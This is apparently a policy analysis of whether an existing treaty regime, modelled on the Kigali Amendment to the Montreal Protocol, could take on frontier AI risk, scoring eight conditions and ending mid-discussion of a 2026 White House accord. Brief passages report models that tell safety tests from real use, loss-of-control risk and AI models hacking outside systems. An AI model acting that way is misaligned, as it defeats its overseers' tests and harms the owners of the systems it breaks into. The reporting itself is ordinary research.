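# Could an existing treaty take on frontier AI risk? An assessment against the conditions for success

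## What does it mean to attach a new problem to an existing treaty?

Governments facing a new international problem can negotiate a new treaty or bring the problem under an existing one. Since 2023, diplomats, scholars and technology executives have argued over which route, if either, suits the most capable AI systems.

A regime is a treaty, or a set of linked agreements, together with its rules, meetings, secretariat and expert bodies. When governments use a regime to deal with a problem that its founders did not have in mind, the regime is the host and the new problem is the guest issue. Attachment is the step that joins them. It can be an amendment, a separate protocol, a change to a list of controlled items, an agreed reading of the existing text, or a decision by the members to widen the mandate of the treaty's organisation. States usually have to ratify an amendment individually at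 home, while members can sometimes change a list or settle an interpretation at a single meeting. Partial attachment means attaching only one component of a problem.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol forms a regime with its meetings, secretariat and fund. This regime became a host in October 2016, when its members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs, gases that industry commonly uses in place of the ozone-destroying chemicals, according to UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. HFCs were the guest issue and the Kigali Amendment was the attachment. It was only a partial attachment of climate change, since HFCs make up about 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions by the figures in UNEP's *Kigali*, and carbon dioxide stayed outside.

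People who cite that precedent for AI tend to skip the last point, that the members added a narrow family of industrial gases and left the larger problem to other treaties. The equivalent for AI might be a regime that covered the specialised chips companies use to train their models, but not the models themselves.

### Extending a body, copying one, or living with many

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts proposals for governing AI internationally into five approaches. First, a state can regulate at home in ways that affect other countries, as with export controls on chips. Second, governments can take the view that existing international law already covers AI. Third, they can adapt existing institutions, for instance by giving the G20 a committee on AI or changing the mandate of a UNESCO research centre. Fourth, they can create a new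 institution modelled on an earlier one, and fifth, they can create one with no such model. Attaching a new problem to an existing treaty is the third approach, though it comes close to the second when members only agree on a new interpretation of the treaty's text.

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" call for a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that no one diverts material to weapons. The phrase causes much of the confusion in this debate because, to a newcomer, it sounds like a plan to hand AI to the IAEA itself. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) recounts that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed something like the IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023, and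 that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. The authority they proposed could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman wants a new agency to learn from the IAEA's governing arrangements, in which a small board, rather than the yearly conference of all members, oversees the work.

These plans treat the IAEA as a model to copy. It would be a host only if its own members gave it the job under its statute. A host already has staff, a budget, members who have consented to something, and procedures that states have used before. States that copy a model can learn from its design, but they must still find the members and money and secure consent. Nor can they copy the years of bargaining that made the original effective. According to *International AI Institutions*, governments set up the IAEA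 in 1957, the agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, it took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained its stronger verification powers in 1997. States that wanted an AI agency like today's IAEA from the start would have to agree at once to arrangements that took forty years to develop.

Objections to modelling a new agency on an existing body should also be separated from objections to giving that body the task. One critic in the review, Stewart, holds that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems in the way they safeguard nuclear material. If he is right, that counts equally against a new agency built on nuclear inspection and against giving the task to the IAEA itself. Drexel and Depp object that governments would find such intrusive oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate. That objection applies most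 strongly to a new agency, since an existing one already has at least some of its inspection rights. A body may also be a poor model for a new agency but a decent host for the task, if the right states belong to it and trust its staff.

In an intermediate case, governments write a new treaty and place it under an existing organisation. Wilson's "Emerging Technologies Treaty", a 2013 proposal that covers AI and other dangerous research, could work that way or stand alone. Each state would still have to consent to such a treaty, so it belongs with new treaties rather than with additions to existing ones.

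The remaining option is a regime complex, in which several regimes cover parts of one problem and none outranks the others. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term to describe the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. Five international institutions shaped those rules, including the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the UN biodiversity convention. Different groups had negotiated the rules in different places, and there was no agreed order of precedence when they clashed.

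In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick expect the same for AI, and on the whole they think it suits the problem. AI needs several kinds of work at once, from building scientific understanding to setting rules for military use, and they see no reason to ask one institution to do it all. Some tasks need every country to take part, others will progress only in a small group, and a few also need companies. A loose arrangement can also start from declarations and shared norms, which matters to them because they think binding treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They acknowledge that with nobody in charge, gaps and duplication appear, and a state that dislikes one forum can move to another or set up a rival.

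Something like this complex already exists. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international instruments and institutions on AI, and they cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred. If governments decide nothing, they will therefore be left with many overlapping bodies. That outcome is compatible with attachment. Klein and Patrick expect states to extend the mandates of existing institutions more often than they build new ones, so the complex would grow largely by attaching AI issues to existing bodies one at a time. They doubt that any single body could govern all of AI.

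### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that companies have not released. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions in chemistry, where older systems did a single job. Some definitions are broader. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group with Chinese and British co-leads, also includes leading specialised models and the software agents and robots that developers build on them. It sets no threshold for model size or training computation, because the frontier moves. That is reasonable for a survey but awkward for a treaty, because negotiators can't list frontier models by name as they can gases. The list would be out of date with the next release.

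The dangers that make people want a treaty are misuse, loss of human control, and military or political destabilisation. The evidence on misuse is already substantial. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts with nominees from over thirty countries, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their hacking operations. It also found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

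Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues had less evidence about this risk. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and they judged that AI systems at that time lacked the necessary abilities, though the relevant ones were improving. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish safety tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

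Destabilisation covers the effects of AI on relations between states and on politics within them, such as an arms race, a crisis that escalates too fast for diplomats to manage, or a government that loses control at home. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists threats to strategic stability and new escalation risks alongside misuse and AI agents that act outside their users' intent, and treats all of them as possible grounds for new agreements between states. The expert assessments give little coverage to destabilisation. The World Internet Conference group left military uses out of its study, and the *International AI Safety Report* has no chapter on them. Governments that wanted to negotiate about military AI would therefore have no common account from either source to start from.

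Five traits of frontier AI bear on whether any treaty could hold it.

Frontier AI offers large economic and military benefits. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and Klein and Patrick point out that major powers compete for the geopolitical rewards as hard as firms compete for the commercial ones. A limit on frontier AI would require both to give up some of these benefits.

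The technology also changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the autumn of 2026 the World Internet Conference group was charting the same kind of progress, with a warning from the testing organisation METR that estimates beyond sixteen hours of human work were highly uncertain. The two measures differ, since METR counts a task length as within reach when the agent succeeds half the time, but the trend is clearly towards longer tasks.

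Evidence of at least the gravest harms is in dispute. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may act too late if they wait. The World Internet Conference group says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites Bodini's contrast with 1945, when Hiroshima gave governments a common picture of what they had to prevent.

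A handful of countries develop advanced chips and AI systems, but algorithms spread, and many models are easy to access across borders. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and nobody can recall such a model afterwards. The problem therefore involves files and ideas as well as hardware that an inspector could count.

The last trait is breadth of use. According to Eurostat figures in the World Internet Conference study, more than 40 per cent of enterprises use AI in two sectors (information and communication, and professional and scientific services), and its use is multiplying in manufacturing, retail and construction. Most treaties deal with one sector or class of goods, but AI is used in nearly every sector, so a treaty body that took it on in full would end up regulating matters far from its own subject.

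### Why governments look first to what they have

An existing treaty is attractive because it already has members, staff and rules. A new one needs a text, signatures, ratifications, a budget, a voting rule and usually a host city, and states bargain over each of these. *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, by Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, offers a theory of how states choose institutions. It assumes bounded rationality, meaning that decision-makers take the first arrangement that is good enough instead of comparing every possible one. States therefore start with the obvious institution for a problem, much as they would refer a new virus such as SARS to the World Health Organization. If several institutions could serve, they select among them. If none fits, they change one, for instance by revising its treaty. They create a new institution only when all this fails, typically after a breakdown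 or a major crisis, as when governments founded the World Bank and NATO in the years after the Second World War.

In this scheme, attaching a problem by amendment is a change, the third of the four steps, while attaching it by interpretation is closer to ordinary use. The theory may fit AI less well, because Jupille and colleagues tested it on global commerce and assume that states have reasons to cooperate. It is unclear whether the leading AI powers have enough reason to restrain themselves. The theory also predicts where states will turn first, not where the problem would be best handled. A body can satisfy diplomats who want to show activity and still do little about the risk.

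Some proposals adapt existing institutions, some create new ones, and some combine the two. Klein and Patrick lean towards adapting existing institutions, as did the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, whose declaration looked to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The OpenAI founders, the campaign group PauseAI, and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, all want a new agency, while *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules with an international AI agency, an agreement on secure chips and an allied project to develop frontier AI, but concedes that governments will not do all this at once and should begin with steps that extend current work.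 *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) has a narrower purpose, surveying past agreements to work out when governments should relax limits on AI once they have them.

China's government chose to create a new institution, proposing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It would be open to any sovereign state, with development as its main theme. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues found that the organization had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but gave it one point out of five for machinery such as a charter, a secretariat and a budget.

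The published literature leans towards new institutions, though less than it appears to. *International AI Institutions* counts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, but the review searched for such proposals and left out most of those for adapting existing institutions. It also warns that states have increasingly preferred to extend existing norms and institutions, and that American policy has been moving away from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. The first trend favours attachment, but the second hurts it, at least where attachment requires an amendment that the United States would have to ratify.

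## When have treaty regimes successfully taken on new problems?

The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate, and several of the states whose consent mattered most opposed it for most of that time. Their reasons for changing position are good evidence of when governments will bring a new problem under an existing treaty.

### How HFCs came under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol first targeted CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams. As governments phased them out, companies switched to HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, and later to HFCs, which do not damage it. But HFCs trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide. HFC consumption grew from almost nothing in 1990 to the equivalent of more than 1,200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2010, according to du Toit's *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under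 the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

In 2009 the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal the next year. Little came of the proposals at first. According to the *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) by IISD, an institute that reports on environmental talks, the parties discussed them in 2011 and tried but failed to agree on an amendment in 2012 and 2013.

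The opponents included Argentina, Brazil, China, Cuba, India and Malaysia. According to du Toit, they argued that HFCs lay outside the protocol's scope, that its resources were limited, and that the climate negotiations should settle the matter first. They also had commercial reasons. Duncan Brack of the think tank Chatham House, writing in Climate Home News, noted that China and India did not want to restrain their growing exports, and that developing countries had only just begun the costly phase-out of HCFCs. Some HFC replacements were flammable or toxic, and many worked less well in hot climates.

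The legal question was whether a treaty on ozone could cover gases that do not harm ozone. The protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, obliges its parties to guard against the "adverse effects" of human activities that modify the ozone layer, and defines those effects to include "changes in the physical environment or biota, including changes in climate". Supporters of the amendment relied on those words, although they fit loosely because the climate effects in question came from gases that leave ozone intact. Brack was more convinced by the argument that the protocol's parties had a moral duty to solve a problem the protocol had created. *Solar Geoengineering and the Montreal Protocol* (Bhasin, Ravindran and Moro, 2022) argues that the protocol promotes the development of alternatives to the chemicals it controls, so its drafters arguably foresaw substitutes such as HFCs,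 and its members were the right people to deal with them.

The negotiators met the objection that HFCs belonged to the climate treaties by keeping them under those treaties too. One article of the amendment, as printed in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), provides that it does not release HFCs from commitments under the UN climate convention or its Kyoto Protocol.

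Brack gives several reasons why the opponents changed their minds. Alternatives became easier to obtain, and rich countries became more willing to pay. The European Union and others regulated HFCs at home, so exporters risked losing those markets. American diplomats spent years trying to persuade Brazil, China and India, and the Paris Agreement of December 2015 also helped. In June 2016 India and the United States announced that they would work for an amendment that year, with more money from donors.

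Cost also mattered to the choice of timetable. Four proposals were under discussion in 2016, and the protocol's technical panel estimated what each would cost the fund that pays for developing countries' conversions. India's proposal would have avoided about 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in developing countries by 2050, at a cost of $9.3–14.2 billion. The North American proposal would have avoided about 76 billion tonnes for $3.4–5.3 billion. The American delegation pointed out that going slowly would therefore cost donors more.

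Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, counts six years of discussion and one of formal negotiation before the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment. She ran the treaty's secretariat at the time, so she is well informed but hardly neutral. In her account, it helped that the parties agreed to work through the technical problems before anyone drafted treaty language. They broke the objections into specific issues, such as funding, safety and exemptions for hot countries, and discussed them in workshops where delegates could speak without defending a national position. They adopted the amendment on the morning of 15 October 2016, after an all-night session.

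### What the amendment requires

The amendment adds eighteen HFCs to the protocol and caps each country's production and consumption of them. The caps are in carbon dioxide equivalent, meaning tonnes of gas multiplied by the warming effect of each tonne over a century, relative to that of carbon dioxide. Under the treaty, a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so a country that switches from the first to the second uses about half as much of its allowance per tonne. Each cap is a percentage of a baseline that combines past HFC use with a share of the HCFCs the country was already due to give up.

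| | Developed countries | Most developing countries | India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| Cuts below baseline | 10% from 2019, 40% from 2024, 70% from 2029, 80% from 2034, 85% from 2036 | 10% from 2029, 30% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 80% from 2045 | 10% from 2032, 20% from 2037, 30% from 2042, 85% from 2047 |

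Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have a slightly easier version of the first column. No country has to give up HFCs completely.

The Montreal Protocol already had most of the machinery it needed. Its Multilateral Fund, which developed countries have financed since the early 1990s, pays the extra costs developing countries bear in replacing controlled substances. China, India and Brazil joined the protocol only after the Fund was in place, and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs it. The committee has also used the money as leverage. China kept building plants to make halons, a group of ozone-depleting chemicals, while applying for money to convert one. The committee responded by restricting funding for countries that were still building new halon plants.

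Trade rules put pressure on states outside the agreement. Parties must license HFC imports and exports, and from 2033 they must ban HFC trade with non-parties, provided at least seventy have ratified, as many more already have. The amendment needed only twenty ratifications to take effect, which it did on 1 January 2019. The negotiators let the willing states start and gave the rest a deadline to join before losing HFC trade with parties.

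### What has happened since 2016

By mid-November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The largest users were not among the first to ratify. China accepted the amendment in June 2021 and India in September 2021, while Brazil and the United States joined only in October 2022, six years after the Kigali meeting.

The early record was poor. CEEW, an Indian research institute, pointed out in 2021 that only 18 of about 50 developed countries had ratified before their first cut was due, and that only 13 had reported data, much of it estimated. It also warned of inflated baselines. The US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a production baseline of 375 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 157 million more than the country reported producing in 2019. A country can make a cut from a baseline like that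 without reducing its actual production.

Since then compliance has improved. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. These figures rest largely on government reports, which scientists have checked against atmospheric measurements for one gas, HFC-23. It is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and the most potent greenhouse gas on the amendment's list. Parties must destroy it "to the extent practicable", yet its concentration in the atmosphere rose by 35 per cent between 2011 and 2019. The gap between reported and observed emissions remained when the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they responded by requesting more analysis and encouraging the voluntary sharing of measurements.

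A second allAfrica story reported that the technical panel estimated the Fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but if it is, the panel's estimate was far too high.

The amendment was still a success. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat projected that without it, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050. But even with willing members, a working fund and decades of practice, the regime did not manage to bring in every country or get accurate figures on the worst gas within ten years.

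### What theory adds

Cooperation on one issue can help or harm another, and political scientists call these effects positive and negative spillovers. In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue that states merge regimes to limit the damage from negative spillovers, not to gain from positive ones. The usual view had been that both kinds push states to merge regimes. The paper tests its argument on environmental regimes.

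States have more reason to negotiate two problems together when work on one makes the other worse than when it helps. If work on one issue already helps another, the states that care about the second benefit anyway, and have no need to tie it to a negotiation with governments that value it less. Damage, however, continues until somebody brings both issues into the same negotiation. HFCs are an example. Each success in phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals raised demand for HFCs, which warm the climate, and no state could fix that inside the ozone treaty without putting HFCs on its agenda.

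Negative spillover does not always lead to a merger, though. *Exploring regime interaction* (Gehring et al., 2004) gives the example of the World Trade Organization, which promotes free trade, and environmental treaties that restrict trade in hazardous waste, endangered species and ozone-depleting chemicals. They clearly interfere with each other, but governments have kept them separate. It seems that harm makes states want to deal with two issues together, but other factors determine whether they can.

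The four steps set out by Jupille and colleagues (use, select, change, create) fit the way HFCs moved between forums. The climate regime was the obvious institution to use because the Kyoto Protocol already listed HFCs. *Building an Effective Climate Regime* describes American negotiators' dilemma over whether to seek cuts in a "super-greenhouse gas" there or in the ozone regime. They also tried the ozone regime (selection), which then needed an amendment (change).

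In the remaining cases, governments build something new although a decent institution is available. *Bad versus good enough (2025)* suggests that this may be due to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad experiences more weight than good ones. If the bias is strong, one bitter dispute may put off a government that has gained from an institution for years, so a host needs more than a good average record. The ozone treaty had an advantage here. Its delegates talk of "the ozone family", and Birmpili thinks pride in past success was perhaps the most important factor in reaching consensus.

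### Eight conditions for attachment

The following list is assembled here from the Kigali case and the theories above. No scholar or institution has published it as a set, and others could draw up a different list from the same material.

1. Shared activity: the guest issue arises from products, firms or sectors the host already regulates. Birmpili notes that the amendment widened the protocol's mandate but kept it within the same sectors.
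2. Usable instruments: the host's existing lists, reports, inspections, trade measures or funds work on the guest issue. Caps on production suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many uses.
3. Affordable restraint: limits cost the important states and firms little, or substitutes and payments make up the loss.
4. Agreed harm: the parties accept a common account of the damage and its cause.
5. Willing key states: the states whose consent matters belong to the host, want the addition, and can adopt it under its voting rule.
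6. Manageable pace: the guest issue changes slowly enough for the host's procedures to keep up. Kigali took seven years to negotiate and six more to bring in the United States.
7. Legal and organisational room: the treaty text allows the addition, and the host has the staff, money and expertise to carry it. China and India's camp disputed both halves of this.
8. Cost of leaving it out: the guest issue, if left outside, damages the host's own aims. This is Johnson and Urpelainen's negative spillover, seen from the host's side.

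The table scores each condition as met, partly met or not met. These scores are judgements, and a total would be misleading, since a proposal that does well on every other condition can still fail because of condition 5 alone. The table scores HFCs twice, at the first proposal and at adoption.

| Condition | HFCs in 2009 | HFCs in 2016 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared activity | Met | Met | HFCs had the same uses as CFCs and HCFCs |
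| 2. Usable instruments | Met | Met | Caps, licences, reporting and the Fund carried over; by-product HFC-23 fits worst |
| 3. Affordable restraint | Partly met | Met | Better substitutes, donor money and long delays for developing countries |
| 4. Agreed harm | Met | Met | The recorded objections were to the forum and the cost, not the science |
| 5. Willing key states | Not met | Met | Brazil, China and India moved from opposition to consent |
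| 6. Manageable pace | Met | Met | Use grew by 10–15% a year, but the gases were known and few |
| 7. Legal and organisational room | Partly met | Met | The parties settled a disputed mandate by amending the text, and donors offered more money |
| 8. Cost of leaving it out | Partly met | Partly met | Most of the damage fell on the climate, which is a secondary concern of the ozone treaties |

Condition 8 scores lower than the theory might suggest. HFCs reduced the protocol's climate benefit, by about a tenth according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. But the ozone layer could have recovered with HFCs in use, so the protocol's main aim was not at stake.

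The negotiators started with a problem that suited the treaty but lacked consent, which they got by making restraint cheaper. Conditions 3 and 5 rose together between the two dates in the table, which suggests that money, substitutes and the threat of closed markets were much of the reason countries agreed. Diplomats can work on those two conditions, but they can do little about whether a problem comes from the same products that a treaty already covers.

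### Solar geoengineering, a harder candidate for the same treaty

Most of the conditions on the list were drawn from the HFC case, so that case cannot be used to test them. Solar geoengineering is a better test, since several states have suggested that the same treaty regime take it on. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The most controversial method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft or other means to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.

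Bhasin and colleagues, who also work at CEEW, ask three questions about whether the Montreal Protocol could govern research on these methods. The first is congruence, or whether the treaty's mandate overlaps with the activity. It does for sulphate particles, which deplete ozone, but not for brightening clouds or whitening roofs. The second is institutional capacity. The protocol's scientific panels have studied stratospheric particles and have the expertise to continue. The third is jurisdiction, or whether this treaty is better suited than others. It is the only one available for harm to the ozone layer, but the London Protocol on dumping at sea and the biodiversity convention have claims to jurisdiction over other effects.

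The protocol passes this test for injection and for other methods that use ozone-depleting substances, though only as an interim home. Bhasin and colleagues would prefer a single new body for all geoengineering, but they don't expect governments to agree on one soon. They also see obstacles inside the protocol, whose controls limit the production and consumption of listed chemicals. Some of the particles in question have other uses, so the parties would want to limit one use without restricting the others. The parties would also need new rules for monitoring and reviewing experiments.

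The states have shown much less interest than the lawyers. When Micronesia, Mali, Morocco and Nigeria raised injection at the protocol's 2018 meeting, the United States, the European Union, Canada and China pushed back. A working group concluded the next year that the protocol's role for now should be to monitor developments and raise awareness. Efforts in other forums went no better. In 2019 Switzerland sought only an assessment of the technologies through a UN Environment Assembly resolution, but withdrew it after opposition led by the United States and Saudi Arabia. Parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering in 2013, but by 2022 too few had ratified it for it to take effect. The biodiversity convention's members agreed on a moratorium in 2010, but it is not legally binding, and the United States is not a member of the convention.

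| Condition | Stratospheric aerosol injection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared activity | Not met | Researchers and governments would do it, not the makers and users of refrigerants |
| 2. Usable instruments | Partly met | Scientific panels can assess it; production caps and the Fund have little to act on |
| 3. Affordable restraint | Partly met | No industry depends on it yet, but leading states may want to keep the option |
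| 4. Agreed harm | Partly met | Sulphates damage ozone; the effects of other particles are uncertain |
| 5. Willing key states | Not met | The United States, the European Union, Canada and China resisted |
| 6. Manageable pace | Met | The technology is at an early stage |
| 7. Legal and organisational room | Partly met | The mandate covers harm to ozone only, and new controls would need an amendment |
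| 8. Cost of leaving it out | Met | Large-scale use could undo part of the ozone layer's recovery |

Geoengineering does better than HFCs on condition 8 and worse on most of the others. It directly threatens the host treaty's central aim, so Johnson and Urpelainen's theory would predict a merger. The theory may yet prove right, since nobody has begun large-scale injection and the damage is still hypothetical, but so far the prospect of harm has not been enough to bring one about. The three-part legal test was more encouraging than the eight conditions because it covers the mandate and institutions but not how burdensome restraint is or who wants it.

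Governments have nevertheless brought a small part of the solar geoengineering problem under the ozone treaties. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, point out that the Vienna Convention already obliges its parties to research and assess activities that may affect ozone. The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel included a chapter on stratospheric aerosol injection in its 2022 report, and the parties then formally noted the possible harm, all without an amendment. Ruddigkeit and colleagues find that no single body can govern all of solar geoengineering, but that existing treaties together leave more room for restricting it than for permitting it. A low score on the conditions for binding limits therefore doesn't rule out useful assessment work, which requires much less of members.

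### How far a list built on few cases can go

The list of conditions rests on one full success, the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment, in which the new issue was unusually closely connected to the existing treaty. The protocol's four earlier amendments, from London in 1990 to Beijing in 1999, are weaker evidence because the chemicals they added depleted ozone, so they already fell within the treaty's purpose. The geoengineering cases show how states obstruct new issues, but there are only a handful, and the same few states appear in most of them.

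A feature of a successful case is also not necessarily a condition for success. The parties might have added HFCs to the treaty even with a vaguer legal basis or without the Fund, and there is no way to test this. The conditions also overlap. A problem caused by firms the treaty already regulates will usually respond to the instruments it already uses, so a proposal that fails one condition may fail another for the same reason. The test on the geoengineering proposal was also not blind, since anyone scoring it already knows that it stalled and might mark it down without noticing.

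Scholars disagree on how much can be learned from the ozone treaty. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* notes that its design has proved hard to copy in other sectors linked to climate change, and says it may be a "fluke case". Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, is more hopeful and thinks the protocol could succeed again, but with other short-lived climate pollutants, which are closely related to what it already covers. Birmpili, who had every reason to promote the model, wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether it would work beyond ozone or outside environmental policy.

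The list is therefore more reliable for finding obstacles than for predicting success. A "not met" score with a clear reason, such as a major power refusing consent, is informative even when the sample is small. If a proposal met every condition, that would show only that it resembles the HFC case in the respects that happen to be on the list.

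## Would governments accept treaty limits on frontier AI?

Brazil, China and India accepted limits on HFCs once restraint became cheaper for them. For frontier AI, affordable restraint (condition 3) and willing key states (condition 5) depend above all on the United States and China, where the leading developers are. A limit here means a rule that stops a company or an army from building, releasing or using a system when it otherwise would. Governments give up much less by accepting safety audits and incident reports, and have been readier to do so.

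### What restraint would cost

Investors expect enormous profits from frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in the leaked prospectus for its share offering, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That funding round alone would be more than twice the highest estimate of what India's proposed HFC timetable would have cost the Multilateral Fund up to 2050, and more than forty times the budget that the ozone treaty's members agreed for the Fund for 2027–2029.

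The comparison is rough. Companies and consumers in rich countries paid for their own move away from HFCs, so much of the cost falls outside the Fund's bill. A limit on AI would also remove only part of what investors hope for. But the gap is probably too wide for either correction to close. Governments also have their own stake in AI. According to Basu, President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and he has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

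Honeywell and Chemours, two large American producers of HFCs, also sold the newer refrigerants meant to replace HFCs, so the phase-down raised demand for the products they most wanted to sell. Frontier AI companies have no good equivalent. A company that gave up training a more capable model could go on selling its present ones, and many customers would hardly notice at first. But it would give up its chance of a lead over competitors, which is largely what its investors are paying for.

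There is also no obvious compensation fund. Under a limit on frontier AI, the largest losses would fall on American companies, and the United States usually pays into funds like the ozone treaty's instead of drawing on them. Countries without frontier developers might still join a treaty in return for cheap access to models and data centres, and China is already appealing to them with its proposed cooperation organization. Their membership would make the treaty look universal but would not restrain any frontier developer.

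The Kigali negotiators also won agreement by giving developing countries later deadlines. In AI, the same concession would let a rival catch up while American companies paused. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that holds this view is unlikely to offer China later deadlines.

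Military losses are harder still to compensate. A fund can replace a factory's lost sales, but money does not restore an army's position relative to a rival. Both sides would lose less under a limit that held them equally, since neither would gain on the other. But each would need confidence that the other was complying, and a model is easier to hide than a refrigerant factory.

### Companies that ask for a slower pace

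Some of the people who would bear the cost say they want restraint. Basu describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

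A company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that do not, but a rule that binds every company leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. A developer that fears its own product therefore has a reason to want a treaty, and restraint under one may cost it much less than its valuation suggests. If several leading developers thought this way and told their governments so, the assessment of condition 3 would change.

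The public statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Companies routinely list grave risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Altman postponed a sale of shares, while OpenAI used its developer conference to launch products that make AI more persistent and independent. Amodei has been the most consistent, but Basu also calls him a "MAGA bogeyman", so his support may not help a proposal in the current White House. The internal warnings are stronger evidence, because employees usually gain little by giving them. But they are evidence about the danger, and they don't reduce what a government thinks it would lose by holding back.

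Condition 3 is therefore not met for limits on frontier AI. It could be partly met if a leading government adopted the companies' argument for common rules, or if rivals found a way to check on each other.

### The White House Accord as a guide to American consent

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the best recent evidence of what the United States will accept. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He described it as "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

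Basu reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. They also agreed on protections against AI systems accessing computers without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite objections from local communities.

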